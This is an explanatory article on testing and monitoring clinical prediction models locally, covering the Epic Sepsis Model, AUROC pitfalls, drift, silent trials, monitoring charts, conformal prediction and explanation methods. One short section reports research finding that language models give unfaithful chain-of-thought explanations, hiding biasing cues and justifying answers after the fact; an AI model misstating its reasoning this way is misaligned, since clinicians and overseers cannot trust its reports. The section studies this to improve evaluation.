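| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
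| Median stay of patients without sepsis, in days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. It also relied less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues' results in Boston were more mixed. Excluding scores after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition, but excluding scores after the first lactate order cut it from 0.89 to 0.75.

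Because thresholds vary between hospitals, a hospital that copies another's threshold may miss more sepsis cases or raise more false alerts. A threshold of 14 already misses 40% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so Michigan would miss more if it used Emory's threshold of 37. If Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of its cases but raise more false alerts.

Even the 60% overstates the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, about 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, the thresholds in the table catch about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Part of the difference between the hospitals comes from how quickly each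 can draw and process blood.

### Why AUROC is higher where most patients are well

The AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical patient without sepsis left after about five hours. AUROC compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't, so it depends partly on who the patients without sepsis are. The model may therefore be no better at recognising sepsis at those two sites.

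Suppose a score ranks a patient with sepsis above a seriously ill patient without it 75% of the time, and above a well patient 97% of the time. At a hospital where half of the patients without sepsis are well, the AUROC is the average of the two, 0.86. At a hospital where 90% of them are well, it is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.95. The AUROC is higher at the second hospital because more of its patients without sepsis are well, although the score is no better at distinguishing sepsis from other serious illness.

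Dutta and colleagues found this pattern within one hospital group. The overall AUROC was 0.89. It was 0.92 among patients the emergency department sent home, who accounted for 68% of all visits, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who had about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. A hospital that wants the alert for its wards should therefore look at results for admitted patients, because the overall figure mostly reflects patients who were sent home.

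Short stays also inflate the AUROC because per-patient analyses usually use the highest score of the whole stay for someone without sepsis. If the model scores patients every 15 minutes, someone who leaves after five hours has about 20 chances to cross the threshold by mistake, while someone who stays a week has 672. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this by evaluating each prediction separately, which lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 in the same patients.

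Case mix does not explain all of the variation between the four systems. Wong and colleagues also think the model is better at predicting infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which are often harder to recognise. The sites with higher AUROCs had more infections that were present on arrival, but also shorter warning times.

### Decay after deployment

A model can fail even at the hospital where it was developed if it stays in use long enough. Van Calster and colleagues cite models for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) that were trained on data from patients at US veterans' hospitals in 2003. By 2012 the rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and patients were older and took different medicines. The AUROC stayed near 0.75 throughout, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

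EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, it initially predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Surgeons were operating on patients with higher predicted risk, while surgery and anaesthesia had improved. EuroSCORE's AUROC didn't decline systematically either, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed that the model was predicting nearly three times as many deaths as occurred.

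A model can cause a shift if people act on its predictions. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and its alerts lead to treatment that prevents half of the expected cases. Staff then record 20 cases instead of 40, so the model appears to overestimate the risk twofold, even though its alerts helped prevent the other 20. If the vendor retrains the model on these records, the new version will give similar patients a 20% risk. With an alert threshold of 30%, it will no longer trigger alerts for them, the extra treatment will stop, and the number of cases will rise back to 40.

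Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do this for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient then meets the definition, and the false alert counts as a correct one.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since staff could see the alerts throughout their study. They point out that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 arrived, and that all four sites were already using version 1 alerts. This is somewhat reassuring, although the overall rate could stay stable even if different patients received the orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They found no decline in performance over almost six months, but the kidney models took years to drift,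 so this provides little evidence about slow decay.

Few developers plan to check whether their models get worse over time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### One-off or recurring validation

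External validation means testing a finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. Researchers disagree about whether it should remain the main test before a model is put into use. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose recurring local validation instead, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at intervals.

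Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a particular hospital works, so they should not be expected to perform equally well elsewhere. They would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. An external test also cannot predict how local staff will respond to the model's output.

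Some models do perform well in other health systems. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model developed at Duke Health, on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. However, emergency departments see many patients who are well and go home quickly, which raises the AUROC.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that one favourable external test proves little, and they also recommend local validation and monitoring. But they want more external studies, because testing at many sites shows how much performance varies. When one model of COVID-19 deaths was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, deaths were on average 0.65 times the number predicted, but in a new group the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. The model's predictions at a new hospital could therefore be far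 too high or far too low, which a test at one other site could not have shown. Testing at many sites is informative only if the sites differ. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* makes the same point about cancer imaging, where a test at a second hospital with the same scanners and similar patients reveals little.

Local validation also needs enough patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. The Boston study included two small critical access hospitals, which together had 102 sepsis cases in almost six months. Neither could have reached even 100 cases alone in that time, and retesting often would be even harder. Small hospitals will probably have to pool their data or rely partly on results from similar hospitals.

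Fine-tuning strengthens the case for local tests, because hospitals that each adjust the parameters of "the same" model end up running different versions of it. The study by Wong and colleagues is therefore evidence about Epic's method of producing local models, and a fifth hospital would still have to test its own version on patients whose data were not used in the tuning. In Boston, for example, the model was trained on about 250,000 visits in early 2023, and Dutta and colleagues tested it on patients from 2024.

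Fine-tuning also does not remove the differences between hospitals, since the thresholds at the four systems ranged from 14 to 37 afterward. Nobody knows how much fine-tuning improved the results, because Wong and colleagues had no untuned version for comparison. Measuring the benefit would require running both versions on the same patients.

A more workable rule is to match the testing to where the model will be used, as *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes. A hospital that builds a model for itself can test it mainly on its own later patients, but a company that sells one widely needs results from several different hospitals. Each buyer still has to test the model locally and keep testing it. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, suggests testing often at first, then less often for devices whose output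 proves stable. That would save work, but a hospital would need to test again after any retraining, new scanner or change in treatment, even if earlier results were stable.

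## How clinicians can check a model in their own hospital

A hospital can do most of a local check before any clinician sees an alert, and the first steps need only the vendor's documents and a sample of patient charts. Models often fail in new hospitals because staff there take measurements, record data or treat patients differently. Ward staff know about these differences before an analyst can find them in the data, so the check needs clinicians as well as analysts.

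### Matching patients, inputs and labels

The check starts with which patients the model is for, where in the hospital it is meant to be used, and what staff should do with its output. The hospital can apply the vendor's inclusion criteria to last year's patients and count how many would have qualified. If the developers tested a score only on adults and the emergency department also treats children, the published results don't show how well the score works for children. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, wants suppliers to disclose this information in something like a nutrition label, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He also advises buyers to ask which other hospitals use the device and whether they are comparable. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals write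 down, before they start, which failures would be unacceptable and when staff should not use the system.

Next, someone has to find the local field that feeds each input and confirm its meaning, unit and timing. Timing errors are easy to miss. A nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure at 8:00 and enter it at 9:30. If a test on old records uses the 8:00 time, the model gets the reading 90 minutes earlier than it would in real use, so it looks faster than it is.

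The hospital also needs a reliable record of who had the condition. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* offers a three-tier scale for grading such records. The top tier requires clinician review, imaging confirmation, or a validated definition with explicit clinical criteria. The middle tier includes validated billing-code algorithms, and the bottom tier covers unvalidated codes and vague definitions. The scale grades only the record, not the model. A hospital that has only billing codes can ask two clinicians to read 100 charts, half of them coded as sepsis, and count how often the coding was wrong.

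### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. Unlike a test on old records, the trial gives the model inputs in the form and at the time they arrive in practice. It is also the last chance to measure the model before its alerts change who gets treated.

*The silent trial* describes a model for infants with obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine flow. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The trial showed this before clinicians received the model's predictions. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed since development. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two separate silent datasets.

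A silent trial should measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists calibration, performance in subgroups, missing data, delays, and how often patients fall outside the group the model was designed for. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system for reading chest X-rays that ran silently in the NHS. Staff reviewed its output afterwards and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents. A hospital running a silent trial should decide beforehand what to do if the review finds a tumour that a radiologist missed. The NHS project used anonymised data, which make it harder to call the patient back.

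The number of cases determines how long the trial has to run. For example, a hypothetical hospital with 300 sepsis cases among 10,000 encounters over 20 weeks sees 15 cases a week, so it would need about seven weeks to collect 100.

Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC or PPV, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients at that site. No formal guidelines exist, and *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), from Adelaide University, which led the review, describes the gap as concerning. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also identify the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge. A buyer should ask how a silent trial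 determined what was wrong with its patients before giving the results much weight.

Silent running is also useful for checking updates. When four US health systems switched to version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, Wong and colleagues kept version 1 running in the background, which let them compare the two on the same patients. With any update, a hospital can instead run the new version in the background and keep the old one live until the new one has scored enough cases.

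### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the invented hospital is deciding between two thresholds for its sepsis score. Threshold B gives the same counts as the earlier two-by-two table.

| Invented example: 10,000 encounters, 300 with sepsis | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 225 | 180 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 75 | 120 |
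| False alerts | 1,940 | 970 |
| PPV | 10% | 16% |
| Alerts per day | 15 | 8 |

Moving from B to A catches 45 more cases and adds 970 false alerts, or about 22 for each extra case. A's PPV of 10% makes the extra alerts look better than they are, because it averages them with the ones B would have raised anyway. Only 4.4% of the 1,015 extra patients A flags have sepsis, compared with 3% of all patients, so the extra alerts are not much better than picking patients at random.

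A is the better choice only if the benefit of catching one more case outweighs the harm of 22 false alerts, which is the same trade-off that net benefit expresses. That depends on what staff do after an alert. If a nurse spends five minutes checking the patient, 22 false alerts take a little under two hours. If every alert leads to antibiotics, 22 people get drugs they do not need. It also depends on whether doctors had already recognised the 45 cases. The hospital can check this in the silent trial by counting how many of those patients were already on antibiotics when the score crossed the threshold.

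### Calibration, subgroups and small numbers

If the model gives probabilities, the silent trial also supplies the data for a calibration plot. An analyst can correct the probabilities if the plot shows an error, but the correction changes which patients cross the threshold, so the hospital has to set the threshold again.

Sometimes a model needs retraining. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using data from Maryland and Florida. One of them, from the federal Medicare agency, performed poorly in both states before retraining. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced the differences between groups of patients. A retrained model then needs to be tested locally.

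Small numbers limit all these checks. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity p measured on n cases is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 300 cases and about 18 with 30. The study by Wong and colleagues included 1,345 sepsis cases at Michigan, which gave a margin of about 3 points.

Suppose 30 of the invented hospital's 300 sepsis cases are in patients from one ethnic group, and the model catches 18 of them. Its true sensitivity in that group could be anywhere between about 42% and 78%. With so few cases, the check would probably miss a serious disadvantage, so the hospital should not report the result as evidence that there is none. Reducing the margin of error from about 18 points to 6 would take 300 cases in the group, or nearly four years of data at this hospital. Large hospitals can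 have the same problem. MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed 103,818 encounters to the Epic study, and only 30 of them involved Asian patients with sepsis.

False alerts are much easier to compare between groups because most patients do not have the condition. If the same group includes 970 patients without sepsis, the margin of error for a specificity of 90% is about 2 percentage points. A hospital may be able to show that one group gets more false alerts long before it can tell whether the model misses a larger share of that group's sepsis cases.

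### Going live with someone in charge

Before the alerts go live, the hospital has to decide who can stop them. *Health Data Management* separates three powers: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding when it is safe to restart. A night nurse may need to override it, but someone who can confirm that the fault is fixed should decide when to restart it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends gradual deployment, with an accountable owner and a rollback plan for high-risk uses. Staff also need to know how to screen for sepsis without the tool, so that screening continues if it is suspended.

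Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, propose a site acceptance test before launch, a chart of who is responsible for what, and monitoring measures that each trigger an action agreed in advance. They present these as templates that nobody has validated, and both have ties to the device industry. Linking measures to actions is sensible all the same, because a hospital that waits for a problem before discussing what to do will be under pressure to keep the tool running. A rule for the invented hospital might look like this:

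| Signal | Action |
|---|---|
| An input stops arriving or changes format | Suspend alerts at once, and restart only after a clinician has checked a sample of scores |
| The alert rate leaves its usual range | Investigate that week while alerts continue |
| Sensitivity or calibration gets worse | Review the missed cases, correct the model and test it silently |
| Correction fails, or the tool is no better than ordinary screening | Retire the model |

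Little is known about how well such rules work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found many calls for ownership of models and for rules on retiring them, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A control chart separates real change from ordinary variation. It plots a measure over time around its usual value, with limits three standard deviations above and below. A stable process crosses those limits only about once in 370 points, so a point outside them is worth investigating.

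At threshold B, the invented hospital flags 11.5% of its 500 weekly encounters, or about 57 patients. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.115 × 0.885), or about 7, so the three-standard-deviation limits are roughly 36 and 79. A week with 90 alerts might mean an outbreak, a new laboratory analyser or a broken data feed. The chart shows only that something has changed, but it does so within a week because it doesn't depend on knowing which patients had sepsis. Hospitals can use the same kind of chart to track missing inputs, average scores and the share of alerts that clinicians override.

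A hospital can measure sensitivity and calibration only once it knows the outcomes. If a model predicts readmission within 30 days, patients who went home yesterday have had only one day to come back, and including them would make the model seem to overestimate the risk. The hospital should therefore group patients by the date of the prediction and plot each group only after its 30 days are over. To do this, it needs the system to store each prediction at the time. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, advise developers to build in a record of inputs, predictions and outcomes from the start.

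Even with complete outcomes, a decline can take a long time to detect. The invented hospital has about 65 sepsis cases a month, so the limits for a monthly sensitivity of 60% are roughly 42% and 78%. If the true sensitivity fell to 50%, the measured sensitivity would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being below the lower limit in any given month, so the decline could go unnoticed for most of a year.

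A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it carries evidence from one case to the next. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, the analyst adds 0.22 to a running total for every missed case and subtracts 0.18 for every case caught, never letting the total drop below zero. These weights are the logarithms of 0.5/0.4 and 0.5/0.6, which compare how likely each result is at the lower and the higher sensitivity. The total tends to stay near zero while the model performs as expected and to climb after a decline. If the alarm is set at 3, the chart will detect the fall after about 110 cases on average, or seven weeks, with a false alarm roughly every 16 months.

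A model may remain accurate overall while getting worse on one ward or with one type of scanner. Separate charts for each ward and scanner type can reveal this, but 20 weekly charts would produce a false alarm about every 18 weeks even if nothing changed. Ardic and Dinc suggest a small set of measures covering discrimination, calibration and performance at the threshold. Someone also has to interpret these measures, because successful alerts prevent some of the cases they predict, which can make a useful model look worse.

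### One patient at the bedside

A doctor who receives an alert has to decide whether the hospital's test results apply to her patient. They may not if the tests didn't include similar patients. For example, if nobody tested the sepsis score on pregnant women, its PPV is not a reliable guide for them, because pregnancy normally raises heart rate and white cell count. The system will usually produce a score anyway, so the doctor has to know who was left out of the tests.

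The inputs behind the score may also be missing or wrong. A loose sensor can record a false heart rate, and some models fill in a missing blood test with a typical value, which makes an untested patient look well. Bakumenko and colleagues want developers to specify how the system handles missing data, for example by falling back on vital signs if the clinical notes are unavailable. At the bedside, it helps if the screen shows which values the model used and how old they are, because a low score based on yesterday's blood results is weak reassurance about a patient who became ill this morning.

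Some systems also give a measure of uncertainty, which can be of two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because patients with the same recorded findings can have different outcomes, so even a perfect model would need more information to do better. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limits, such as having learned from few similar patients. A risk of 20% expresses aleatoric uncertainty. A range around it, such as 5% to 45%, usually expresses epistemic uncertainty and means that the 20% is a rough guess. If the uncertainty is aleatoric, another test may settle the question. If it is epistemic, Bakumenko and colleagues think the model should abstain and leave the decision to the clinician.

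### Conformal prediction and abstention

Conformal prediction is a way of deciding when a model should abstain. Instead of one answer, it produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a model distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The method works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Collect 99 patients with a confirmed diagnosis whom the model did not learn from.
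2. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. This is the patient's error score. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 95%, the score is 0.05.
3. Rank the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis that would have an error score of 0.65 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 35%.

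If a patient's probabilities are 80% for adenocarcinoma and 20% for the other cancer, the set contains only adenocarcinoma, but at 55% and 45% it contains both. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, which applies the method to these two cancers, counts a set with both as an abstention because it doesn't decide between them.

The 90% comes from a simple argument. If the new patient is drawn from the same source as the other 99, her error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is within the cutoff, and the set then includes her true diagnosis. In general, for a chosen error rate α:

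P(the set contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

Even a poor model can meet this guarantee by giving both diagnoses more often, so a buyer should also ask how large the sets are. All the models in the lung cancer study reached their targets, but at 95% coverage one of them gave a single diagnosis for 31% more image tiles than another.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so the error rate can be higher among those who get a single diagnosis, whose results a doctor would act on. Suppose 1,000 patients have sets with 90% coverage, and 400 of the sets contain both cancers. Those 400 sets cannot be wrong, so all 100 errors fall among the 600 patients who got a single diagnosis, giving them an error rate of 17%.

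Coverage can differ just as much between groups of patients. If it is 94% among 900 patients and 54% among the other 100, the overall figure is still 90%. *Beyond Heuristics*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals, gives the same warning about types of molecule. Developers can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, but they need enough confirmed cases in each and must know in advance which groups matter. No cutoff can guarantee 90% coverage for a particular patient, because the calculation uses only her rank among the other patients.

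The guarantee also fails if new patients differ systematically from those used to set the cutoff. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested four versions of the method, each set to 95% coverage, on pancreatic cancer patients from a different cohort. The best reached 85%. A hospital that relies on conformal prediction therefore needs to set the cutoff using its own patients and reset it as its patient population changes.

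A rising abstention rate can signal such a change before outcomes are known. *The dashboard says “perfect”* tested this on software that detects attacks on computer networks. When the data came from a different year, the standard model's coverage fell from 90% to between 15% and 38%, but its abstention rate rose to between 42% and 85%, which anyone monitoring it would have noticed. But this signal is not reliable. In the pancreatic cancer study, the version with the best coverage never abstained, so its errors would have gone unnoticed until someone checked the diagnoses.

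### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report some local testing. In the federal survey for 2024, 82% of them had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had done so for bias. 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias, and both shares had risen since 2023. For 2023, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy and 44% for bias.

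These figures come from the hospitals themselves and do not show how good the tests were. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. A smaller survey of 25 health system executives suggests that testing methods vary widely. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% evaluated outside AI tools before using them, with methods ranging from formal test cases to limited pilots. Only 44% had a dedicated testing platform or environment, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *New research* (2026).

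Independent hospitals test their models less than hospitals that belong to a larger system. In the 2024 federal survey, 41% of independent hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of system hospitals, and 31% had done so for bias, compared with 62%. Many independent hospitals probably have no analyst to do the work.

A hospital without analysts can still do a rough check by reviewing charts. A clinician can read 100 alerts and judge how many were correct. If the PPV is 16%, this estimates it to within about 7 points. She can then check how many of the last 30 patients treated for sepsis the model flagged in time. With a margin of error of 18 points, that sample is too small to tell a sensitivity of 60% from one of 50%, but it would reveal a model that catches only one case in five.

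Outside help is growing but still limited. Catalonia offers evaluation as a shared service to teams that deploy AI, though *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* describes its structures as early-stage. In the United States, ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, and its network for reporting device problems now accepts reports about AI. Until such services are widely available, a small hospital can ask the vendor for results from comparable hospitals and pool its cases with theirs. If it can neither get those results nor review its own charts, it has no good grounds for turning the alerts on.

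## How explanations are made, tested and used

Testing a model on local patients shows how often it is right, but not how it arrives at an output, which a doctor who disagrees with an alert usually also wants to know. Developers can build a model simple enough to read, or train a complex one and add a separate method that explains its outputs afterwards. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* reports that this second approach, called post-hoc explanation, dominates current clinical AI.

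A points score is an example of a readable model. Suppose a sepsis score gives two points for a raised lactate, one for low blood pressure and one for age over 70, and alerts at three. These rules are both the model and its explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. A doctor can redo the sum, see that the score leaves out the white cell count, and work out which finding would have to change to stop the alert.

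Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also count some neural networks as explainable by design in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. One type compares a scan with stored typical cases. Another learns attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each part of the image. The researchers think these built-in explanations could be more reliable than ones added afterwards, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well attention weights reveal how a network reaches a decision. "Explainable by design" can therefore describe a three-line score or a network with millions of parameters, and a doctor can check only the score by hand.

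An explanation added to a model comes from a separate calculation about what the model did, so it can be wrong even if the model's output is right. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, as opposed to how plausible it looks. The common explanation methods fail in different ways.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to split the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. Clinical software usually labels them SHAP, after a popular method for calculating them.

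Suppose a sepsis model uses only lactate and age, and gives one patient a risk of 15%. To share out the credit, the method needs to know what the model would predict with less information:

| What the model knows about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 3% |
| Lactate only | 9% |
| Age only | 5% |
| Lactate and age | 15% |

Together the two inputs raise the risk by 12 points. Lactate adds 6 points if it comes first (from 3% to 9%) and 10 if it comes after age (from 5% to 15%). Age adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second. The method averages over both orders:

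lactate = ½(9 − 3) + ½(15 − 5) = 8 points

age = ½(5 − 3) + ½(15 − 9) = 4 points

The credits add up to the 12 points, as they always do. For a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's prediction from only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always ½.

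The doctor sees two bars, one of 8 points for raised lactate and one of 4 points for this patient's age. Separately, lactate adds 6 points to the predicted risk and age adds 2. Together they add 12, and the method splits the extra 4 points equally between them. The bars therefore don't show that lactate adds more to the predicted risk once age is included (10 points instead of 6).

The values also depend on a set of reference patients, which the chart seldom shows. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from these patients and averages the predictions. The 3% baseline is the average risk in that set. If the vendor replaced a reference set of emergency patients with one of intensive care patients, the baseline would rise and the credits would change, even though the patient and the model were the same. The number of groups to consider also grows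 quickly with the number of inputs, exceeding a million with 20 inputs, so software often approximates the values.

None of this shows causation. Lactate's 8 points mean that the model predicts a higher risk when given this patient's lactate level, not that lactate causes sepsis or that lowering it would help her. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths among intensive care patients in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that the patient would soon die. A Shapley chart could accurately give that visit a long bar, but preventing such visits would not prevent deaths. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly read such associations as causes.

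The credit assigned to each predictor can also change with the patients used to train the model. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* ranked predictors by Shapley value, but cautioned that the ranking was specific to its model and might not be stable in a small group of patients from one centre.

Clinicians tend to like these charts. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many cardiovascular staff approved of them because they matched clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most, and it did. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A chart that matches expectations is weak evidence that a prediction is right, because a model can rely on the correct marker and still give it far too much weight.

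### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the output. Such maps dominate research on explanations in medical imaging. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Twenty of the studies used Grad-CAM, the most common type of map.

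An image network converts a scan into many coarse grids, each responding to a pattern such as an edge or a texture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if the response in each grid changed slightly. It weights the grids by that amount, adds them together and stretches the result over the scan. Occlusion, a slower alternative, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

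A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the colour lies over the heart on a chest X-ray, the model may have responded to an enlarged heart, a pacemaker or fluid around the heart. A radiologist who already suspects an enlarged heart will probably take the map as confirmation.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the two-input example, suppose the system alerts at a risk of 10%. Without the lactate result, the patient's risk would be 5%, and without her age it would be 9%. Changing either input to a typical value could therefore stop the alert. The software has to select which change to show, and the doctor may not learn that there was another.

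The change may also be useless as advice. A patient cannot become younger, and a drug that lowered her lactate without treating the infection would lower the score but leave her in the same danger. For images, a second model redraws the scan as it might look without the disease. The redrawn scan can mislead if that model also alters something unrelated to the disease.

Opinions of counterfactuals differ by audience. The largest study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed randomly assigned 118 people, who were not medical experts, to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which redraw the image, did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that highlight regions. When Ketabi and colleagues asked radiologists and trainees what would make a model explainable, counterfactuals were the least popular choice, at 33%.

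### A language model's stated reasoning

Language-model assistants can explain an answer in sentences, often by writing out steps, called a chain of thought, before giving it. These steps resemble the reasoning in a doctor's notes, but the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and they may not describe how it reached the answer.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises the evidence from outside medicine. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with biasing cues that the explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also justify answers after the fact under ordinary prompts, at rates that vary widely between commercial models. Grading an explanation against a list of criteria cannot detect this, because every step can be medically correct without having influenced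 the answer. Evaluators have to change something, such as the prompt, and observe the effect.

### Tests of faithfulness for images

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything the network had learned, and drew the maps again. A faithful map should change completely. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but those of another method, guided backpropagation, stayed much the same because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. Two of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review nevertheless used guided backpropagation. The test can only rule methods out, because a map that changes when the weights change may still misrepresent a particular prediction.

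Many evaluators compare the map with a radiologist's markings instead. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the radiologist and the map each mark 4 square centimetres and 2 of those overlap, the score is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. This measures plausibility, meaning agreement with what an expert would expect, and can be misleading as a test of the explanation. If a model relies on the chest tube to detect collapsed lungs, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly, while a map that highlighted the lung would score well and hide the model's fault.

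Plausibility and faithfulness therefore need separate scores, which is what Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose. They work at the FDA and call faithfulness fidelity. The two scores together are more informative than either alone:

| | Map highlights the disease | Map highlights something else |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | The model probably uses the disease | The model probably uses a shortcut |
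| Low fidelity | The map gives false reassurance | The map reveals little about the model |

To test fidelity, Ketabi and colleagues suggest altering the features that an explanation highlights and measuring the effect on the model's performance. If erasing the highlighted patch of a scan changes the output no more than erasing a random patch of the same size, the explanation is probably wrong. This test is also flawed, because a scan with a patch erased is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

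Lago and colleagues also score consistency (whether similar images get similar explanations) and usefulness (whether the explanation improves the user's performance). They demonstrated the first three scores on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one artificial lesion in a known place. The maps changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and the rotation of the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. One example rotates the image by 50 degrees, which is further than a patient is likely to move, but X-ray doses vary in practice.

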